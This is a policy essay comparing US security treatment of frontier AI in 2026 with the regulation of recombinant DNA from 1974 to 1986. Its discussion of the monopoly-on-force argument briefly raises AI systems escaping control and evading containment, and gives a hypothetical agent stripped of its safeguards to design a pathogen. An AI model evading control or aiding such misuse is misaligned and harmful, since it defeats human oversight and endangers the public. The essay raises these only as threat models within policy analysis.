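# How governments respond to superintelligent AI as a national security matter, compared with how they regulate biotechnology

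## Product regulation and security treatment: the terms of the comparison

Governments treat most biotechnology companies as makers of products. The company tests a new drug, and a civilian agency reviews the results and decides whether the drug can be sold. Writers on AI have long argued over whether a government would treat a company building superintelligent AI the same way or as it would treat a private army. Officials in Washington began to face this question in practice in 2026.

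In both AI and biotechnology, private firms do the research, raise the money and own the results, and knowledge that helps to cure a disease can also help to start one. The case for treating AI differently rests on scale. It usually starts from the claim that a powerful enough private AI would break the state's monopoly on force, which is its claim to be the only body that may use or authorise violence on its territory. Biotechnology companies have seldom seemed to pose that kind of danger, although some of the organisms they handle have seemed to.

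### Superintelligence and the companies that might build it

AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A system that outperformed every programmer but could do little else would not qualify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which borrows heavily from nuclear strategy, calls superintelligence the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb and concludes that it is "inescapably a matter of national security". No government has yet had to deal with a company that owned a superintelligent system. The evidence from 2026 concerns weaker models and what officials fear from the next ones.

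Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a thief who copies one large file gets most of what the developer paid for. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to protect weights much as they protect other sensitive information.

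The private-army comparison reflects a fear that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including states. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. Only a "strategic monopoly" amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, because it would remove that deterrent too, perhaps by using AI to find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might provide such a monopoly because it would speed up all later military invention, but they don't put a probability on it.

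They also write almost entirely about states as the holders of such a lead. They list three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape control. They do not include domestic companies, although they remark that powerful corporations are financing the projects that aim at superintelligence. Extending their paper to the private-army comparison requires a further argument about what a state can tolerate within its own borders.

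### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

Since September 2026 the US administration has used nearly the same word for something much broader. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes and older documents. For now, the new term covers exactly what federal law already called artificial intelligence.

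The statutory definition is very wide. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* paraphrases it as covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, a class that seems to include spam filters.

The names of government bodies are therefore weak evidence of what officials believe. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to keep foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Officials could want both bodies without ever having considered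 whether a machine might outthink humanity or a company might come to rival the government.

In the same week as Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the older meaning of "superintelligence" when they proposed banning it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the ban as a line drawn against "one type of AI". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill's penalty for developing superintelligence would match the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. For now, spelling is a rough guide to which meaning is intended, since researchers, Sanders and Casar write the term as one word and the administration writes it as two.

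The official meaning may still narrow. Trump's order gives his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. But only Congress can put a new definition into statute, and the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order places no obligations on private parties. Late in November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details.

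### How the two treatments differ

Product regulation allows a firm to sell a product once it has shown a civilian agency that the product meets a published standard. American drug law is the usual example. Security treatment is state control that officials justify by threats to the state, typically with secrecy, wide executive discretion and limited rights of appeal. Drug law differs from security treatment in what the state controls, which agency is in charge, what procedure it follows and how much it keeps secret.

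Drug law mainly regulates selling. Section 505 of the federal drug act, in the Social Security Administration's copy of *P.L. 75–717* (1938), forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. A company needs separate permission to test the drug on people, but it may generally know how to make the substance, publish the recipe and hire whom it likes. Security treatment starts much earlier and can cover materials, knowledge, staff and mere possession, whether or not the holder intends to sell anything. For an AI company, it would mainly cover the model weights, chips and researchers, and only secondarily the chatbot it sells. The Sanders–Casar bill is of this type because it forbids development itself.

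The choice of agency matters because agencies answer to different people. Görgen (2026) draws this contrast in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, a commentary on a leaked draft order of May 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a civilian regulator that Congress created to protect public health. Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would have run classified evaluations of the most capable AI models, while civilian bodies would only have helped decide which models the scheme covered. An intelligence agency's legal task is to protect the United States, and it reports to the congressional intelligence committees. Görgen adds that this mandate does not cover a user in São Paulo or Lagos. By contrast, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies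 not to have early access.

The two approaches differ most in procedure. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to approve a drug, it sends the applicant a letter. If the applicant asks for a hearing, the agency must give written notice of the opportunity for one and base its refusal on a reason from a published list, according to *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application), CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. To withdraw an approval, the government must also offer notice and a hearing. It can suspend a drug at once if it finds an imminent hazard to public health, but a hearing must follow quickly. The same rules include a section on judicial review, according to Counsel Stack's list of their contents. Under security treatment, the government often issues an order before the company can argue against it. Officials can act on their own finding, with immediate effect,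 and may withhold some of their reasons as classified. The company may still be able to sue, though perhaps without seeing all the evidence against it.

The FDA is a little less open than Görgen suggests when he contrasts it, as an agency whose evaluations the public can read, with agencies for which classification is the norm. Drug companies keep a good deal of information confidential. According to FDA's *new drug and antibiotic regulations part 3*, safety and effectiveness data become available to the public once the agency could lawfully approve a generic copy, which may take years. Still, this disclosure follows a known schedule. No such schedule was known outside government for the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models. The administration finalised the framework in August 2026 but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework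 for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the rules were secret as well as the test results.

### One technology under both

Product regulation and security treatment are two ends of a range, and one technology can fall under both at once. A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine needs product approval for the vaccine and security registration for the bacteria. In the United States, a civilian commission licenses nuclear power stations, while nuclear weapon designs are secret by law.

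In the summer of 2026, after a rather confused process, AI ended up somewhere between product regulation and security treatment. In April Anthropic had limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a process in which models would reach the public only "after they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Within a week he told viewers that nobody in the White House wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI (The Star, *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*, 2026). The licensing idea had met resistance from the industry and from other parts of the White House, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive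 Order*. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of one version of the executive order because he feared it would slow American companies down.

The order Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, but they may decline. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the clause under which the scheme must not be read as "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, repeated in July that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

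So the order left out the compulsory part of the drug model, and its agencies and secrecy came largely from the security side. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber-defence bodies are to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models to examine more closely, and that confidentiality and nondisclosure rules cover the testing. Companies also have reason to like those rules, because they protect trade secrets. The order is less compulsory than anything a drug maker faces, but in who does the testing and who may read the results, it is closer to intelligence work than to the FDA. This report keeps the four points separate because a single label, "regulation" or "securitisation", would hide that difference.

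There was also no general statute behind the order that could have settled the matter. Representative Lori Trahan complained at the time that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI. The blogger thezvi reprints her statement in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. A government without such a law turns to powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

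### Legal tools and the five questions

Most of those powers are American and fairly old, and they range from ordinary permits to outright ownership.

- A licence is a permission without which an activity is unlawful, usually with conditions that the holder must keep; both a drug regulator and a security agency can issue one.
- Export control is law that forbids giving listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners without a licence.
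- The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and direct some private production.
- A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that shuts a supplier out of some or all government work.
- Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. Writers on AI also speak of soft nationalization, in which state control grows step by step while the company stays privately owned.

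The same policy tool can be mild or harsh depending on how officials apply it. An export licence requirement means some paperwork for a company if officials routinely approve applications, but it can close off the company's foreign market if they refuse every one.

It is easier to compare an AI company with a drug maker, a reactor builder or a cryptographer if we ask the same five questions about each: what the state controlled, which body controlled it, what procedure that body followed, what burden this placed on the private party, and who had leverage. Leverage here means the power to hurt the other side, or to do without it, if talks break down. A state can withhold a permit or a contract, and ultimately send the police. A company can sue, move abroad or publish what it knows, and it also has leverage if it is the only supplier of something the state badly wants.

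A 1973 Supreme Court opinion, available on Justia, illustrates how the government regulates a product. A company sold drugs containing citrus bioflavonoids, compounds that supposedly stopped bleeding from fragile capillaries. An expert panel had found no proof that they worked for any medical use. The FDA, which controlled the sale of these drugs, gave notice of an opportunity for a hearing on its proposal to withdraw their approvals. The company went to court to argue that its drugs were exempt from the requirement to show that they worked. The FDA would not pause its own proceedings in the meantime, and the company submitted no adequate, well-controlled studies to them. It stood to lose permission to sell this group of products, but the rest of its business was not affected. The company was able to take its claim to the Supreme Court, but it had no leverage beyond that lawsuit, because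 the government did not depend on the products and had no reason to fear them.

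## Why a state might not tolerate a private superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about superintelligence as a contest between states. In March 2026, two American newsletter writers applied similar reasoning to a company and its own government. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery, argued that the government could not accept what Anthropic was asking for. The economist Noah Smith agreed a few days later in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026).

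### The argument from the monopoly on force

Put in order, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A state needs a monopoly on force in its territory. If a private body could defeat it, it could no longer make laws and enforce them.
2. Superintelligence would give whoever controls it power that rivals the state's.
3. A company in control of a superintelligence would therefore end the monopoly, even if its owners never meant to use that power.
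4. So the state will seek control of the company or of its AI before that happens, whatever the company intends.

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force. This definition allows for private guards and arms makers, as long as they act with the state's permission. Lockheed Martin can build fighter jets without alarming the US government because the air force decides where they fly. On Weber's definition, a company may build something very dangerous, but it challenges the state's monopoly if it also keeps command of what it built.

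States have sometimes tolerated great private power. The British East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men in 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. But it used that army far from London, and Parliament increased its control over the company from 1773 until the British government took over the company's rule of India in 1858.

The best-known defence of the claim about power is *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He listed six abilities that would matter most: improving AI itself, planning strategy, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. A system that excelled at one could use it to acquire the others. By hacking, for example, it could gain computers and money, then use them for weapons research. Bostrom thought the leading project's advantage would depend on how quickly AI went from roughly human to far superhuman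 ability. If this took days or weeks, the leader would probably end up with no close rival. If it took decades, several projects would probably get there at about the same time. A sceptic can therefore reject premise 2 by denying either that intelligence turns into power or that any one company would get so far ahead.

Bostrom worried mainly that the AI would end up in charge. Smith assumes that the AI will stay obedient and considers who would give it orders. He writes that if Anthropic won the race to superintelligence, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would be "the Emperor of Earth", whether or not he embraced the title.

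Thompson sets a lower threshold for government intervention. He asks what would follow if we took literally Amodei's remark at Davos in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons. A company with something comparable would also limit what the United States could do. Thompson thinks the government would have every incentive to destroy that company if it then tried to dictate terms to the military. He thinks either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

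Thompson concedes that current models are nowhere near rivalling the American military, so his argument depends on how capable AI will become. He returned to this argument in June, writing that people who thought the newest model too weak to justify drastic action were missing the point, because the next model, or the one after that, would be strong enough. The passage is reprinted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a blogger's collection of reactions to the government's order against two Anthropic models.

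Readers disagreed about what Thompson was arguing. Nilay Patel, who edits the technology site The Verge, called it a "full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber (2026), another technology writer, read it as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson does believe that elected leaders should direct the military, but he says he is making the cruder point that the people with guns will not allow a rival power to emerge. This is a forecast, and it could be accurate even if the outcome were unjust. It also covers only what a state would want, and Bostrom treated whether a government would notice such a project in time as a separate question.

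### Why drug companies escape it

A drug doesn't give its maker the power to coerce a government. A company with the only cure for a cancer can charge an exorbitant price or refuse to sell, and people will die. But the government can override the patent or pay another firm to make the drug, and the police can arrest the company's directors without its cooperation.

An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people, but it would be a poor tool for ruling them. A ruler has to find opponents and respond to what they do next, guard buildings, and collect taxes. A superintelligent system could in principle help with all of these tasks, while a virus can't do any of them. A contagious disease is also hard to aim, and it can infect the people who released it and their supporters. Anthrax is easier to direct because it doesn't pass from person to person, but an attacker would depend on the wind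 and have to produce enough for every victim.

Two sects have tried to gain power with disease. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, as a trial run for keeping local voters at home on election day. They made 751 people ill and never won control of the county. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money, trained scientists and a leader who expected to rule Japan, sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. It used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

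Incompetence contributed a lot to these failures, so they are weak evidence about what a better-equipped group could do. The Soviet Union was far more competent and produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. But it kept the programme secret, so it could not threaten anyone with these weapons and relied on nuclear missiles for that.

Suppose a company engineered a contagious virus and secretly vaccinated its own staff. It could then threaten the government at much less risk to itself, and the government might well give in to some demand. This would meet Thompson's standard, because the company would be limiting the state's freedom of action much as North Korea does. It would not meet Smith's, because the company could carry out its threat only once, and would then be left with a ruined country, no police force and a virus that might mutate past its vaccine.

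Biotechnology therefore differs from AI more as a means of ruling a country than as a means of blackmailing one. This fits how governments regulate biotechnology, with product rules for most companies and security rules for certain organisms. An AI company's model weights are both the source of danger and its main asset, so a government can hardly guard against the danger without controlling the asset.

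### Four narrower reasons for control

A government could reject the argument about force and still want influence over a frontier developer. It might fear theft by a rival state, misuse by customers, loss of control over the AI, or dependence on a single military supplier. Biotechnology shares all of these risks to some degree, and the first two almost fully.

A stolen vial of a pathogen is much like a stolen copy of model weights, because the thief can reproduce either one as often as he likes. Stealing an ordinary drug formula costs the owner money but seldom endangers a country. This is one reason governments guard pathogen collections much more closely than drug factories.

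Smith illustrates misuse with a story about an angry teenager called Eric, who gets hold of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and removes its safeguards. He has it design a deadly form of Covid with a long incubation period and order a sample from a laboratory. Smith uses the story to ask why the law treats AI agents so much more lightly than guns or tanks. In March he guessed that nobody had yet used an agent for an attack on that scale. He accepts that a ban would be costly, as would treating cars like guns, though both can kill a crowd. In the story, Eric needs two companies, an AI developer and a laboratory willing to make the virus. Either could stop him, so the state has as much reason to police the laboratory's customers as the developer's.

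In biotechnology, the equivalent of losing control of an AI is a laboratory leak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. An escaped organism may spread and evolve, but it doesn't work out how to get around a quarantine, as many AI researchers fear a superintelligent system would. The fear of losing control is a weak reason for handing AI to the state, because a government's superintelligence could escape too, just as the anthrax escaped from a state-owned plant.

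The Pentagon's stated worry was dependence on Claude, which until shortly before the dispute was the only model of its kind available for classified work. Officials feared that Anthropic might withdraw it in the middle of an operation, or that Anthropic's restrictions would reach the military through contractors whose products ran on Claude. The Pentagon had similar trouble with biotechnology around 2000, when it had to cut back its anthrax vaccination programme because its only supplier, a Michigan company called BioPort, could not satisfy the FDA's manufacturing inspectors. A second supplier solves that kind of problem, but it would not solve the one Smith describes, since two private superintelligences could threaten the state as easily as one.

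### Objections to the argument

The fullest reply in March came from Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration the year before. In *Clawed* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he accepts that a private firm probably shouldn't use a contract to set policy for the military. But he notes that suppliers routinely restrict the use of their goods. A satellite company may exclude certain countries, and a fighter jet may come certified only for certain conditions. Two administrations had agreed to Anthropic's terms. If the Pentagon no longer liked them, Ball writes, it could have cancelled the contract and adopted a purchasing rule to keep similar terms out of classified AI work. He argues that by threatening the company's whole business, the Pentagon showed every American firm that it keeps its property only until the government wants it for national security. He expects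 AI companies to pay more for capital as a result.

Smith answers that "this isn't a question of law or norms or private property". That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the law alone would restrain a frightened government, but it does not address Ball's point about what a government ought to do when a milder remedy is available. Thompson's two options omit the milder remedy, even though he says in the same essay that replacing Anthropic with another supplier would be a fitting end to the standoff. For a company that sells chatbots and coding tools, cancelling the contract would have been enough. The harsher options make sense only in light of the superintelligence the company may build later.

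Ball also warns against confusing control by the government with control by the people. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, makes a similar point from the right. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports his warning that conservatives should fear a central government AI even more than a central bank digital currency. The argument from the monopoly on force leaves out this danger. A government with its own superintelligence would need far fewer soldiers, police officers and clerks to obey its orders, and their refusal has often been the last check on bad orders.

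Still, Ball takes the worry about private power seriously. In an interview with Wiblin, he spoke of dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion. In June he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) that a model like Anthropic's Mythos "implicates the sovereignty of the state itself" and that no company could do that and stay above politics.

In the same essay, Ball imagines a United States with a large drug industry and no FDA. A company releases a cancer drug without going through a voluntary testing scheme, and a few patients are hospitalized. The government, which has no experience weighing side effects against benefits, bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, a system with almost no rules has become extremely strict. Ball means this as an analogy for the government's June order against Anthropic. It also raises the possibility that some of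 the difference between how states treat drug makers and AI companies comes from the drug industry having a regulator and the AI industry lacking one, rather than from anything special about AI.

Another objection is that the argument applies to every frontier developer, but the Pentagon acted against only one. If AI belongs in the same class as nuclear weapons, the government should not have been content to leave OpenAI and Google alone. Yet on the day it announced the designation of Anthropic, it made a deal with OpenAI for classified work. Thompson would answer that Anthropic was the company openly claiming independence from the government. Smith applies his argument to all of the leading developers, so he does not need that answer.

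By the summer, events had given Smith's view some support. At the end of June, OpenAI held back the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Kahn (2026). By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all agreed to let the government review their models, and officials were pressing Meta to do the same, according to thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #4*. But the choice of first target looks political. Ball notes that the administration saw Anthropic as an enemy but had not given the same label to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that he links to the Chinese military. He asks readers to imagine the reaction if a President Kamala Harris had put export controls on Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company, without giving a reason. According to thezvi in *AI #176 Part 2*, Krishnan, the departing White House adviser, replied "I don't think about future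 governments" when asked whether a future Democratic government might use the same powers.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI system may be extremely good at many tasks and still have little power unless people give it access and authority. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to be rebuilt around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, because organisations must find uses for it, change their habits and satisfy safety rules. They therefore favour making society more resilient, and they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted organisations because that would create the concentration of power people fear. If they are right, a frontier developer is an important supplier of software, and a state has no good reason to treat it like a private army.

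Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most businesses will change slowly. But a developer that wanted to coerce a government could run the system itself, without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt it, and some of the abilities Bostrom describes, especially hacking, need no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although it matters most here. These points weaken their timetable more than their distinction between capability and power. Even a brilliant strategist needs weapons, factories and people to take orders, and a government can watch for those.

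The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. The June order was the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model, according to Fortune (2026), but officials issued it out of fear of cyberattacks, a much smaller threat than the loss of the state's monopoly on force. It shows that officials will act long before superintelligence arrives, but not that they would be right about what superintelligence could do. Ball also found the Pentagon's earlier move ironic. As he understood it, the administration believed that AI progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. If it had, Anthropic was selling something that would soon be a commodity, and the government had no great danger to fear from it.

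Competition might remove the problem, since several developers at about the same level could restrain each other. Thompson writes that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and he favours models with openly published weights for that reason. This is in tension with his main argument, because if many people hold comparable systems, no company has a power base that rivals the state, and the government can run its own copy.

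Smith thinks competition would produce a handful of "warlords", with the government as one more subordinate power. He has a point, because a balance among private companies protects them from each other but does not put the state above them. Medieval barons checked one another for centuries while kings struggled to govern. How well competition protects the state depends on whether the state has a comparable system and how far ahead the leading company is. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Competition answers Thompson fairly well while the leading models are similarly capable, but it would no longer do so if one company got far ahead.

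### How AI came to count as a security matter

Officials respond to threats without first settling whether they are real. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes this process and calls it securitization. Someone with standing declares that a thing people value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the government gains room for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience does not accept it, the attempt fails. Acceptance is more likely when the speaker has authority and when the danger resembles something that people already fear. The theory helps to explain why Thompson's argument about AI found listeners in 2026, but it cannot be used to judge whether he is right, because it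 deliberately leaves open whether the danger is real.

AI executives had for years invoked the familiar danger of nuclear weapons. Spyglass, a technology newsletter, observed in June that Anthropic had often equated AI with nuclear weapons and was now facing export controls. The investment firm a16z took the comparison further, asking its readers what they would do about an imaginary private company called McBombalds that had invented the atomic bomb and kept its own arsenal. The firm concedes that the answer is not obvious.

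Sacks twice used AI companies' own statements about the dangers of AI against them in June. Early in the month, he blamed chief executives who had played up AI's enormous risks for the popularity of Senator Sanders's bill to give the public half of the big AI companies, and said he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax". Tom's Hardware reports that on 13 June, the day after the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, he defended the government by pointing out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He implied that the company therefore could not complain when the government treated the model as a weapon.

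The jibe is fair about the language, but Anthropic had asked for a different remedy. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, quotes an essay that Amodei published a few days before the order. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only for four named kinds of risk and based on a third-party assessment. That is close to how the FDA treats a drug. The government issued the order without a published standard or an outside assessment. Companies can persuade officials that their product endangers the nation, but they can't choose how the officials respond.

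Officials' views also shifted. Ball recalls that in the spring Sacks played down Mythos by suggesting that Anthropic was like the boy who cried wolf. In June Sacks defended an emergency order against it. By September he was telling CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

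## Genetic engineering, 1974 to 1986: scientists' rules become product regulation

In July 1974, eleven American biologists warned that some of their own experiments might be dangerous. They worked with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. The biologists asked the government agency that funded much of their research to draw up safety guidelines, and it did. By 1986, American officials were treating products made with recombinant DNA much like other drugs, foods and pesticides, and no security agency had taken charge of the technique. Half a century after the biologists' warning, Anthropic gave similar warnings about AI and received an emergency order it had not requested.

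### From a pause to guidelines

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread widely. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They could not punish anyone who ignored them, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

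In February 1975, 155 people, 21 of them journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that nearly everyone agreed most of the research could go ahead with adequate containment. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment had to be. Physical containment would include airlocks and filtered air. For biological containment, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

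The participants also worried about what would happen if they failed to agree. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them about liability for negligence and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thinks this talk made them more determined to finish the rules themselves. The next morning, only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter.

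A day later a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The full NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1, close to an ordinary laboratory, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers. A scientist who broke the guidelines risked losing NIH funding but committed no crime.

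Donald Fredrickson, who became the NIH's director in 1975, preferred guidelines to regulations because he expected to revise them as knowledge grew. But the first set barely changed for two and a half years. Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the NIH had not included a way to change them, and opponents fought over how to do it. The version that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and provided for the rules' steady revision and even their eventual abolition.

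### Cambridge and Congress

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often quarrelled with Harvard, asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that the vote left work at lower containment levels untouched.

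The city then asked a board of residents, none of them research scientists, to study the danger. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously found that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The ordinance of February 1977 banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the laboratories. Unlike the NIH, Cambridge could bind private companies, because it used a city's long-standing power to prevent threats to public health. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, protested to his university that the city now forbade research that the NIH allowed.

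Congress came close to passing a national law. Members introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a federal commission to license research facilities, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. None passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. The danger had also begun to look smaller. Infectious disease specialists, who had hardly been consulted on the first guidelines, thought it very unlikely that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic.

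### The companies that nobody had to regulate

Because the bills failed, the NIH guidelines bound private companies only if they took federal money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) says that companies complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that the FDA and other agencies compelled them. Both accounts are probably partly right. At the end of 1978 the health secretary asked regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to industry, and a firm that hoped to sell a drug had good reason not to annoy the FDA. Firms were also wary of sending their plans to the NIH, because the agency had limited ability to protect trade secrets.

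The guidelines affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. The San Francisco firm Genentech built its insulin genes chemically, which largely spared it the strict rules for DNA taken from human cells. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, a founder of the rival firm Biogen, feared delay in Cambridge, so he took some of his cloning experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher cloned rat insulin genes in early 1977 using a plasmid (a ring of bacterial DNA) that the NIH had not yet certified. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) treats the breach as a sign that the rules were weak once money was at stake.

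*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that companies in the Boston area came to prefer strict rules that a city had already settled, although some companies in California moved to wherever the rules were loosest. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge, partly to be near Harvard and MIT and partly because the political battle there was over. It helped to revive the city's ordinance, which officials had repealed by accident. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It would not accept an annual vote on its permit, which could have closed a plant that had cost it millions, and the city agreed to an annual inspection instead.

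A second firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in the neighbouring city of Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and the aldermen refused a permit and began to consider a ban. The firm gave up on Somerville, opened in Boston after another fight, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

### Patents and the Coordinated Framework

In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that a living organism can be patented if a person made it and it differs markedly from anything in nature. Investors valued such patents even more than a stable permit. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, had made a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil, and the Patent Office had refused to patent it because it was alive. The majority knew of the warnings about genetic engineering, but answered that research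 would continue with or without patents and that Congress should weigh the dangers. The dissenters thought Congress should also decide whether to extend patents to bacteria.

A patent lets its owner exclude competitors in return for publishing how the invention works. That bargain makes sense only if the state is willing to let the knowledge spread. Genentech sold shares to the public in October 1980, before it had a drug on the market, and their price more than doubled on the first day.

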